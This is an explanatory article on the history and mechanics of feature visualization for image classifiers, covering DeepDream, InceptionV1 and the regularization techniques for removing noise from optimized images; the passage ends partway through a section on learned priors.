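# Feature visualization, the Lucid library and the Distill journal at Google Brain

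## How an image classifier works and what its hidden units are

Feature visualization is a method for finding what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make one chosen part of the network strongly active. The resulting optimized image shows a pattern that strongly activates that part, such as fur or the rim of a wheel. Researchers at Google Brain and Google Research developed the method between 2015 and 2019 on networks that classify photographs. They released it as code, first as DeepDream and later as a library called Lucid. They published most of the results in Distill, an online journal that two of them edited and that included interactive figures. The best-known account of the method is *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017).

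An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this work are convolutional neural networks. According to the Stanford course slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), these networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and a different design, the transformer, has since displaced them.

### From pixels to scores

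A network receives an image as an array of numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes a new array from the one before. The layers between the input and the final scores are called hidden layers.

Most of the computation is one operation repeated many times. A filter is a small block of learned numbers, called weights. Li and colleagues use the example of a 5-by-5 filter on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so the filter has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds a learned constant, the bias. The sum is large when the patch matches the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the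 filter by one pixel and computes the next sum. The filter fits into the picture at 28 × 28 places, so the output is a map of 28 by 28 numbers.

A layer applies many learned filters at every position of the image, and each filter produces its own map. One such filter is called a channel. A neuron is one channel at one position, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. "Unit" is used loosely for either a neuron or a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in Distill, describes the output of a layer as a cube, with two axes for position and one for the channel. A neuron is a single cell of the cube, and a channel is a flat slice through it. The numbers in the column of cells at one position form the activation vector for that patch of the image.

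Filters after the first layer work on channels instead of colors. *Summit* (2019), which describes a tool for exploring classifiers, explains that the network computes one channel by sliding a separate slice of the filter over each channel of the previous layer and adding up the resulting maps. A wheel detector can therefore combine the outputs of several curve detectors, each with its own weight.

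After each filter, the network applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

Pooling shrinks the maps. Max pooling with a 2-by-2 window keeps the largest number in each 2-by-2 square. If a 4-by-4 map has the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4, this leaves 6 and 8 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The stride is the distance the window moves at each step. Here it is 2, so the height and width halve. Filters can also have a stride above 1, which shrinks the map in the same way.

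Each neuron depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. With 3-by-3 filters, the receptive field is three pixels wide after one layer, five after two, and seven after three. Pooling speeds up this slow growth. After pooling with a stride of 2, neighboring positions are twice as far apart in the original image, so every later filter spans twice the distance. Neurons in early layers can therefore respond only to small patches, while those in late layers can respond to whole objects.

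The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second logit drops to −1, the first class's probability rises to 0.84 although its own logit has not changed. An optimizer generating an image of a class can therefore raise that class's probability just by lowering the other classes' logits. *Feature Visualization* reports better-looking images from optimizing logits than from optimizing probabilities. It gives this side effect as the standard explanation, and adds that softmax may simply be hard to optimize through.

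### InceptionV1

Most of the work used a single network, InceptionV1, which *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. It won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet Large-Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which had 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five highest-scoring ones. On that measure, the entry had an error rate of 6.67%, against 7.32% for the runner-up. The team achieved this by averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each picture. One network with one crop had an error rate of 10.07%, which is the fairer figure here because feature visualization examines one network at a time.

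The network begins with ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine larger blocks. Each block has four parallel branches. Three use filters of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 positions to detect patterns of different sizes, and the fourth applies max pooling followed by a 1 × 1 filter. A 1 × 1 filter combines only the channels at one position. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, padding at the borders keeps all four outputs at the same height and width, and the block stacks their channels into one array.

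Large filters need many weights, so a layer of 1 × 1 filters first reduces the number of channels. In the first block, the 5 × 5 branch takes 192 channels as input and outputs 32. Applying the 5 × 5 filters directly to the input would take 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. The network instead reduces the 192 channels to 16 before applying them, which takes 15,872 weights across both layers.

The research on feature visualization names the blocks mixed3a to mixed5b. In the design that Szegedy and colleagues published, they have these sizes:

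| Block | Grid of positions | Channels | From the 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and pooling branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 192 + 208 + 48 + 64 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 160 + 224 + 64 + 64 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 128 + 256 + 64 + 64 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 112 + 288 + 64 + 64 |
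| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 256 + 320 + 128 + 128 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 256 + 320 + 128 + 128 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 384 + 384 + 128 + 128 |

After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions and computes the 1,000 logits as weighted sums of the 1,024 averages. Receptive fields grow quickly through the layers. The published filter sizes and strides imply that a neuron in mixed3a depends on at most 59 by 59 pixels, and that by mixed4b the widest receptive fields exceed the 224-pixel input. As receptive fields grow, the units respond to different things. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) gives the example of one neuron that responds to a dog's ear and another, in an earlier layer, that responds to a high-contrast vertical line.

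The literature uses the word "neuron" loosely. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) counts 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers, ending with mixed3a and mixed3b, but this is the number of channels. Counting each position in a channel separately gives more than two million neurons in the same layers.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used InceptionV1 because the network's neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", which the paper could not explain. Researchers kept using InceptionV1 long after better classifiers existed, largely because so much was already known about it.

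### The gradient with respect to the image

Feature visualization uses the gradient to find which way to change each pixel. Consider an image of two pixels, with values 0.5 and 0.4, and one neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias. Its activation is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. Raising the first pixel by a small amount raises the activation by twice that amount, and raising the second pixel by a small amount lowers the activation by that amount. The gradient of the activation with respect to the image is the list of these rates, (2, −1). Adding 0.1 times the gradient changes the image to (0.7, 0.3) and raises the activation to 1.1. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, further steps end at the optimized image, (1, 0), which has an activation of 2. It is bright where the weight is positive and dark where the weight is negative.

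Training uses a different gradient. It holds the image fixed and changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Suppose the neuron should have output 1 for the original image, and let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the error, −0.4, times the pixel values, which gives (−0.2, −0.16). Subtracting half of this gradient from the weights changes them to 2.1 and −0.92, and the activation for the same image becomes 0.682, closer to the target. Feature visualization starts after training, keeps the weights fixed and changes only the image.

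In a real network, the rates depend on the current image because ReLU and max pooling switch different paths on and off, so the program must compute the gradient again at every step. It uses backpropagation, which is also the standard algorithm for computing gradients in training. Backpropagation works backward from the chosen neuron through the layers and returns one rate for each of the 150,528 input values.

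The same gradient can be used to fool a network. An adversarial example is a real input changed slightly and deliberately so that the network gives a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for photographs changed in ways that people could not perceive. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple method and demonstrated it on InceptionV1. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved each input value by 0.007 in the direction of the corresponding sign. This step corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record, yet it changed the classification.

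Their explanation is that tiny changes add up. If a weighted sum has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε × *m* × *n*. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is about 10.5.

Untrained networks also have this weakness. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that in convolutional networks with random weights, a single gradient step flips a two-class decision with at least 95% probability. Measured as vectors, the step is smaller than a typical image by a factor on the order of the square root of the number of input values. The proof requires a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLU, though they conjecture that the result extends to it.

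An unconstrained search for an image that strongly activates a unit tends to produce fine-grained noise that doesn't resemble anything. *Feature Visualization* links this noise to adversarial examples. Much of the work of developing feature visualization went into suppressing it.

### Two questions about a network

Olah and colleagues divided research on understanding these networks into two threads. In feature visualization, researchers use example images to show what a unit responds to. In attribution, they try to determine which parts of a particular input, or which units inside the network, were responsible for a particular output. Some earlier papers had used the term "feature visualization" for attribution.

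A common form of attribution multiplies each input by its gradient. In the two-pixel example, the first pixel contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the second 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, which add up to the activation of 0.6. The result is exact for a single weighted sum but only approximate across many layers, because the gradients hold only for small changes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used this method between hidden layers and class scores, but acknowledged that no attribution technique was clearly the right one.

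### People and dates

Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka presented DeepDream in 2015. Olah and Shan Carter edited Distill, which started in 2017 and published *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, on November 7 of that year. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed on March 6, 2018. Its authors included Olah, Carter, Schubert, Mordvintsev, Ian Johnson and Arvind Satyanarayan, who was then a visiting researcher at Google Brain. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the release of Lucid in a Google post with the same title as the paper. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter, Schubert, Johnson, Olah and Zan Armstrong, came out on March 6, 2019. By then the work was a collaboration between Google and OpenAI.

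## 2009 to 2015: from the first optimized images to DeepDream

The method is six years older than DeepDream. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal wanted to know what units beyond the first layer respond to. A first-layer unit's weights form a picture because there is one per pixel, but a deeper unit's weights apply to the outputs of other units and don't form a picture. Researchers could pick out the dataset images that activate the unit most, but they would have to decide how many to keep, then guess what the images have in common and which part of each one matters. Erhan and colleagues proposed searching all possible images instead of only those in a dataset.

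### The problem as posed in 2009

They wrote the search as a maximization problem:

x* = arg max *h*(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here *h*(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for the image x. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and "arg max" means the image that gives the largest activation. The constraint fixes the norm at ρ. Without it, if the unit computed a simple weighted sum, the search could raise its activation forever by multiplying every pixel by larger and larger numbers.

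If a first-layer unit has weights 2 and −1 and the input's norm is fixed at 1, the input that activates it most is about (0.89, −0.45), with an activation of 2.24. For every first-layer unit, the solution is a scaled copy of the weights, so the method gives the same picture researchers already had for that layer, the only one they had a picture of. The method also allows negative pixel values. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 for one dataset, but got worse results.

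For deeper units, they used gradient ascent. Starting from random pixels, they repeatedly changed the image to increase the unit's activation, rescaling it to the dataset's average norm after each step, and stopped when the activation hardly rose. They used two early types of network that learn without labels, and trained them on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of 12 by 12 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. The optimized images for some third-layer units contained shapes resembling digits, and those for some units trained on the patches showed corners.

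Optimizing from nine random starts mostly produced the same image. This surprised Erhan and colleagues, because a deep unit could have many local maxima. They also tested each optimized image on the other units in the layer and found that it mainly activated the unit it was made for. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the search no longer converged on a single image. They suspected that larger images were too varied for one simple picture to describe a deep unit, though they expected convolutional networks to help.

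### From digits to photographs

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman at Oxford applied the method to a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Because the training data was labeled, they knew which class each output unit stood for and could generate an image for any named class. They maximized the class's logit minus a penalty on large pixel values. The paper also introduced saliency maps, a form of attribution that shows the size of the class score's gradient at every pixel of a real photograph.

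Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used optimization to find out how much information about a photograph each layer keeps. They recorded a layer's activations for the photograph, then started from noise and searched for an image with the same activations, while penalizing abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. They recovered a faithful copy from every convolutional layer, though the copies were fuzzier for deeper layers. From the last layers they recovered parts of a flamingo, repeated at several positions and sizes. Those layers had evidently kept information about what was in the picture but lost much of the information about where it was. With a weaker penalty, the images still matched the activations closely but hardly resembled photographs.

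In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried to produce recognizable images but got unrecognizable ones. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Their main network was AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier. In five runs with an encoding that favors regular patterns, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes reached 88%, about the same as for natural images. Many images scored above 99.99% although people could not tell what they were supposed to show. Nguyen and colleagues could also reach 99.99% with Simonyan and colleagues' procedure, and those images were mostly unrecognizable too.

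They attributed this to the boundaries a classifier learns between classes. The region assigned to a class can be far larger than the part that contains real photographs, so an image can lie deep inside the region for "baseball" and still be far from any photograph of a baseball. It only has to contain features that distinguish the class, such as red stitching on white. Researchers who want a recognizable image therefore have to add their own constraints.

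In June 2015, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues combined several such constraints in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. They released optimized images for every unit of a network much like AlexNet, along with a viewer that displays all the activations live while a person moves objects in front of a webcam. With the viewer they found a channel that responded to human, cat and lion faces, although ImageNet has no class for faces. Another channel seemed to detect dog faces, judging by its nine strongest dataset examples. Its optimized images also contained hints of flowers, and the channel did respond to flowers on a blanket in front of the camera, a response the dataset examples had not revealed.

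### The Google post of June 18, 2015

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) brought this line of work to a wide public with *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They began with class images, starting from noise and changing it to raise the network's score for a class such as "banana". This worked well only once they also required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighboring pixels. They found it surprising that a network trained only to tell images apart held so much of the information needed to generate them.

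In the post's best-known example, the images generated for the dumbbell class contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to separate the object from its usual surroundings, perhaps because it had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm. They suggested that visualization could help correct such training mistakes.

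The images are good evidence that arms raised the dumbbell score, but they don't establish that the network would miss a dumbbell photographed on the floor. The post reported no test on such photographs and no check of the training pictures, and offered its explanation only as a possibility. Still, the example showed how an optimized image can suggest a fault to test for.

The rest of the post described a variant with no chosen class. The program takes any photograph, selects a layer, and amplifies whatever that layer detects. Mordvintsev and colleagues summed up the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" Early layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while later ones add whole objects. If part of a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the first change makes it more birdlike. This strengthens the layer's response and leads to a larger change in the same direction, until a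 detailed bird appears. The post called the technique "Inceptionism", after the network, and the name DeepDream came with the code release.

In *DeepDream*, an article adapted from the book *The Artist in the Machine*, the historian of science Arthur I. Miller dates DeepDream's invention to the night of May 18, 2015. Mordvintsev was then working in Zurich on SafeSearch, Google's filter for unwanted search results, and studied neural networks on the side. By Miller's account, the Oxford group's papers gave Mordvintsev clues about how to proceed. The first input was the cat from a picture of a cat and a beagle. In the output, the cat had extra eyes on its head and haunches and doglike features all over its body. Mordvintsev posted several such images on an internal Google site, where they spread quickly.

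### The DeepDream algorithm

Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for an image that reproduces a layer's activations. DeepDream changes an image to make the layer's activations larger. It maximizes the sum of the squared activations of all neurons in the layer.

Squaring the activations determines which patterns grow. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 1, so the objective is 9 + 1 = 10. Raising the first activation by 0.1 adds 0.61 to the objective, while raising the second by 0.1 adds only 0.21. For very small changes, the objective increases at a rate of 2*a* for an activation *a*, so the rates here are 6 and 2. The program computes the gradient for the image by adding the two neurons' gradients, weighted by these rates. The first neuron's gradient therefore gets three times the weight of the second's, and a neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing.

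This matters most when a change to one pixel raises one activation and lowers the other. Suppose that brightening a pixel by 1 raises the first activation by 1 and lowers the second by the same amount. The objective then rises at a rate of 6 − 2 = 4, so the program brightens the pixel. Once the activations are 3.5 and 0.5, the rate is 7 − 1 = 6, and the first neuron's advantage has grown. If the objective were the plain sum of the activations, the two effects would cancel and the pixel would not change.

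Google's code for this is a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, titled *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. Caffe is the software framework that runs the network. The notebook uses InceptionV1 and by default amplifies the output of the block that Caffe calls inception_4c, which corresponds to mixed4c. One step has five parts:

1. Shift the image by a random whole number of pixels, up to 32 in either direction, both horizontally and vertically. Pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.
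2. Run the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Set the gradient at that layer equal to the activations themselves, and use backpropagation to compute the gradient for every pixel value.
4. Divide this gradient by its average absolute value, multiply it by 1.5, and add it to the image.
5. Undo the shift and clip all values to the range from 0 to 255.

The random shift, or jitter, helps suppress noise. In the third part, the code uses 3 and 1 where the calculation above gave 6 and 2, but the steps are the same because the normalization in the fourth part removes any common factor. The notebook describes the objective as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Its gradient points in the same direction, so the steps are again identical. Normalizing also keeps the step size steady when raw gradients are very large or very small. Apart from clipping, each step changes the pixel values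 by 1.5 on average.

The program works at four sizes, called octaves in the notebook, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. For the notebook's example, a picture of clouds 1,024 pixels wide, the widths are about 373, 522, 731 and 1,024 pixels. The program takes ten steps on the smallest copy, then subtracts the unaltered copy from the result to leave only the added detail. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next larger copy of the original photograph, and takes another ten steps. It repeats this process up to full size, for 40 steps in all. A receptive field has a fixed width in pixels, so it covers more of the scene in a smaller copy. Patterns from the first round therefore end up large in the final picture, and later rounds add smaller ones.

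A convolutional layer can slide its filters over an image of any size, so the program does not need to shrink the picture to 224 pixels. For the full-size cloud picture, mixed4c has a grid of 36 by 64 positions. Each position has 512 channels, so the objective sums about 1.2 million squared activations.

To make an animation, the notebook crops each frame to the central 95% of its width and height, enlarges the crop to full size, and runs the procedure on it again, for 100 frames. The last frame would cover a region about six pixels wide in the original image, so almost everything visible comes from the network. The process can also start from noise.

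The notebook also shows how to steer the result with a second picture, the guide. For each position in the layer, the program computes the dot product of the activation vector with every activation vector from the guide. It then uses the guide vector with the largest dot product as the gradient, in place of the activations. In the example, a photograph of flowers guides the cloud picture.

### Why dogs and pagodas appear

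The dogs in DeepDream's images come from the training data. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the contest's organizers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds in 2012 to test whether classifiers could tell similar things apart. The category list then stayed the same, so InceptionV1 was trained on those breeds too. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) puts the share of dogs in the challenge dataset at 12%.

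A network trained to separate so many breeds probably has many channels for fur, snouts and eyes, and the sum of squares is large when many channels are active. Nguyen and colleagues had already suggested that AlexNet had more units for dogs and cats than for other things. They offered this as one possible reason why their fooling images scored poorly in those classes, but they did not count the units.

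ImageNet also has many classes of household objects, but these seldom appear in the pictures, so frequency alone does not explain what appears. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* suggests that household objects have too little in common visually. All birds have eyes and beaks, while a saxophone looks almost nothing like an umbrella. People are also rare in the pictures, and only three of the ImageNet classes are types of person.

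The starting photograph suits some patterns better than others, so towers and pagodas tend to grow along horizons, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear among leaves. Many of the images in the June post came from a second network with the InceptionV1 design, trained on a dataset of places assembled at MIT. Starting from pure noise, that network produced architectural scenes. Because the procedure was the same, the change of subject probably came from the training data.

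### The code release and the art that followed

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the notebook in *DeepDream* on July 1, 2015, after programmers and artists had asked how the images were made. Users could supply a picture, choose the layer, number of iterations and amount of zoom, and plug in another trained network. The notebook required Caffe, which was hard to install, so others soon built websites that processed uploaded pictures. *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (2015), a recap on Tyka's website from later that month, lists seven of them. The notebook is still available in Google's *deepdream* repository, which has been read-only since December 22, 2023.

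Artists took up DeepDream within days. Rhizome, an organization for digital art, reported on early works such as Antony Antonellis's *A-ha Deep Dream* and traced the dog faces to the 2012 contest. The news site The Conversation compared how the network over-interprets pictures to how people see things in Rorschach inkblots. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* counts DeepDream among a few algorithms that revived interest in AI art, and suggests that pictures of mutant cars would not have had the same effect.

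### What DeepDream could not show

A DeepDream image shows what activates a layer as a whole. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the procedure as activating all the units of a layer at once. If an eye appears in a cloud, a viewer can't tell whether one channel responds to eyes or several channels for curves, dark spots and fur were active together. The result also depends on the original photograph, because a neuron that is inactive at the start has no influence until other changes to the image activate it.

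A layer may also have a unit for a pattern that doesn't appear in the image. According to the notebook, some patterns arise much more often than others, and the strong ones crowd out the weak. On the page *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), for example, the artist Gene Kogan describes finding chalice-shaped bowls, which rarely appeared otherwise, by amplifying different layers, including a small group of channels within mixed3a. To learn what one unit detects, researchers had to return to the 2009 formulation and maximize that unit alone.

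## 2015 to 2017: how noise was removed from the images

Maximizing one unit without restriction mostly produces fine speckle, and according to *Feature Visualization*, tuning the step size does not help. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs also appears, but speckle still dominates the image.

Speckle is a high-frequency pattern. A pattern's frequency is the number of times it repeats per pixel. Stripes one pixel wide repeat every two pixels, so their frequency is 0.5, the highest possible in a row of pixels. A pattern that changes from dark to light and back once across a 128-pixel image has a frequency of 1/128.

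### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise arises in backpropagation, when the gradient passes back through layers that shrink the image. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explained this in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. A filter three pixels wide that moves along a row two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, and pixels 2, 4 and 6 once. If all the weights are equal and all the outputs matter equally, the gradient is twice as large at every second pixel. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical effects multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others, in a checkerboard-like pattern.

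This happens whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 7 × 7 filters and a stride of 2, so away from the borders each pixel falls under 9, 12 or 16 filter positions. Learned weights could compensate for the difference, but Odena and colleagues observed that training seldom removes the checkerboards in the many image-generating networks that use the same operation to enlarge images.

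Max pooling adds a less regular pattern. In the earlier 4-by-4 example, pooling kept the numbers 6, 8, 3 and 4. A small change to any of the other twelve has no effect on the output, so their gradient is zero. Odena and colleagues saw disorderly noise alongside the checkerboards and attributed it to max pooling. The positions of the zeros depend on the image, which would explain the disorder. A unit in mixed4b comes after three max pooling layers and one convolution with a stride of 2, so several of these patterns overlap in its gradient.

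Odena and colleagues showed the effect of the stride in two experiments. In the first, they ran DeepDream with the image always in the same position and got severe artifacts. When they shifted the image at each step, the artifacts became weaker, because the large gradients fell on different pixels each time. In the second, they trained an image generator against another network that scored its output. The generated images had strong artifacts when the scoring network's first layer had a stride of 2, and very mild ones when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

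Uneven gradients explain which pixels change most, but not why the finished speckle activates a unit so strongly. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that the causes are not fully understood. The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial examples probably accounts for the rest. Many tiny changes add up when each has the same sign as the weight it is multiplied by. Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out that noise structured this way is very unlikely to occur in natural images. Training on photographs therefore probably does little to make a network ignore it.

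### The range from noise to photographs

Every remedy restricts the search, and *Feature Visualization* orders the remedies by how strongly they restrict it. At one extreme, an unrestricted search produces an adversarial example. The unit responds to this image, but the image reveals little about what the unit does when the network processes a photograph.

At the other extreme, researchers search only a dataset, so every result is a real picture but also contains things that have no effect on the unit. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone does not show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. An optimizer with few restrictions is unlikely to add a branch unless it raises the activation. Stronger restrictions make the image more natural, but also more likely to contain things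 that merely tend to occur alongside what the unit responds to.

Three families of methods lie between these extremes: penalties on high frequencies, random transformations of the image, and learned models of what images look like.

### Penalizing high frequencies

The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the activation. If *a*(x) is the activation for the image x and *R*(x) is the penalty, the search becomes:

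x* = arg max (*a*(x) − *R*(x))

Each step then adds a multiple of the gradient of *a* and subtracts a multiple of the gradient of *R*.

Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced total variation as the penalty when they reconstructed photographs from a layer's activations. It adds up the differences between neighboring pixels:

*R*(x) = Σ [(right neighbor − pixel)² + (lower neighbor − pixel)²]^(β/2)

The sum runs over all pixels, and the exponent β controls how heavily large differences count. For a single row of six pixels, the penalty works out as follows:

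| Row of pixels | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sharp edge: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual change: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

With β = 1, the penalty is no larger for a sharp edge than for a gradual change, so it discourages speckle without blurring edges. But Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it left small spikes in the images. Max pooling passes on only a few positions, and the optimizer could match the activations by changing the image at those positions alone. The spikes added little to the penalty because, in two dimensions, the penalty for an edge grows with its length, and a dot has a very short outline. With β = 2 the spikes disappeared, but the images looked washed out because the penalty was now smaller for gradual changes than for sharp edges.

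Mahendran and Vedaldi also penalized extreme pixel values by adding up the sixth power of each pixel's difference from the average image. Doubling the difference multiplies that pixel's penalty by 64, so this term hardly affects ordinary values but strongly discourages extreme ones.

Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise. After each gradient step, they applied a slight Gaussian blur and shrank all pixel values by a small fixed proportion. This produced more recognizable images than their unrestricted search. A smaller learning rate strengthened the regularization, because the gradient added less at each step while the blur removed as much as before.

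Blurring an image is equivalent to taking a gradient step on a penalty. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave, its coefficient *c*. A blur multiplies each coefficient by a factor *b*, which is close to 1 for low frequencies and smaller for high ones. The equivalent penalty is ½ Σ *w*|*c*|², a sum of squares, or L2 penalty, with a separate weight *w* for each frequency. A gradient step of size ε on this penalty changes *c* to (1 − ε*w*)*c*, which matches the blur if *w* = (1 − *b*)/ε. Since *b* is smaller at high frequencies, *w* is larger there.

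Suppose that at every step the gradient adds 1 to the coefficients of two waves, and the blur multiplies the slow wave's coefficient by 0.99 and the fast wave's by 0.5. Each coefficient grows until the blur removes as much as the gradient adds, which happens at 100 for the slow wave and at 2 for the fast one.

Edges also consist partly of high-frequency waves. For example, a blur might replace each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's. This turns the speckled row 0, 1, 0, 1 into a uniform 0.5, as intended, but it also turns the edge 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1. If a unit detects edges or fine texture, blurring can remove what the image is supposed to show.

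In 2016 Mike Tyka instead used a bilateral filter, which also averages neighboring pixels but gives little weight to those with very different values. For a pixel *p* and a neighbor *q* at distance *d*, a common choice of weight is:

exp(−*d*²/2σ₁²) × exp(−(x_p − x_q)²/2σ₂²)

The new value of *p* is the weighted average of all its neighbors and itself. The constants σ₁ and σ₂ determine how quickly the weight falls with distance and with the difference in value. If σ₂ = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 reduces the weight only to 61%, so the filter smooths faint speckle. Across an edge from 0 to 1, the weight is practically zero, so the edge stays sharp. Strong speckle also survives for this reason. *Feature Visualization* rates the bilateral filter as only a slight improvement on blurring.

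### Random transformations

Noise usually works only if every pixel is in exactly the right place. A search can exploit this by requiring the image to activate the unit even after small random changes:

x* = arg max E[*a*(τ(x))]

Here τ is a random shift, rotation or change of size, and E is the average over all such transformations. The program approximates this average over many steps. At each step, it picks one transformation, applies it to the image, computes the gradient for the result, and carries the gradient back to the original image.

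Randomly shifting the image suppresses fine patterns such as one-pixel stripes. If the image moves sideways by one pixel, every bright stripe lands where a dark one was, so a weighted sum that responded positively to the stripes now responds negatively. Over many random shifts, the two effects cancel. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, and it keeps about 98% of its effect. Shifting also has an advantage over blurring, because it keeps edges sharp.

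Large shifts do little harm when the objective is a whole channel. Neighboring neurons in mixed4a are 16 pixels apart in the image, so a 16-pixel shift moves a pattern from one neuron to the next and leaves the channel's total activation unchanged, except near the borders. Shifts penalize only patterns that depend on how the image lines up with the network's grid. Rotation and scaling also penalize patterns that depend on an exact angle or spacing. *Feature Visualization* found even small transformations very effective, especially when combined with a method that suppresses high frequencies.

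These methods and the frequency penalties make small areas of the image look natural but have little influence on its overall arrangement. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe images for the class "bell pepper" that contained several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin. The optimizer could also be responsible, since adding another piece of skin raises the activation more easily than rearranging many pixels into a whole pepper.

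Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried to reduce such duplicates in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). They divided the optimization into five phases and concentrated the later changes near the center of the image, so that the search would settle on one object. In the fourth phase they optimized only the center, for 30 steps. The images had far fewer duplicated fragments, partly because the method favored a single centered object. Such an object is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned the shape of the whole object.

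### Learned priors

A prior is a model of which images are plausible. The penalties above are simple priors that researchers designed by hand, but a network can learn a much more detailed one from photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a learned prior in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016).

They began with a layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, that describes each picture by 4,096 numbers. They trained a second network, the generator *G*, to reconstruct the picture from these numbers. The training also rewarded *G* for images that a third network could not tell from real photographs, a method known as a generative adversarial network, or GAN. They then fixed the weights of both the generator and the classifier and searched for the best set of 4,096 numbers, the code h:

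h* = arg max (*a*(*G*(h)) − *R*(h))

Backpropagation runs from the chosen unit through the classifier to the image, and then through the generator to the code. *R* was a small L2 penalty on the code, and the program also kept the code's values within limits.

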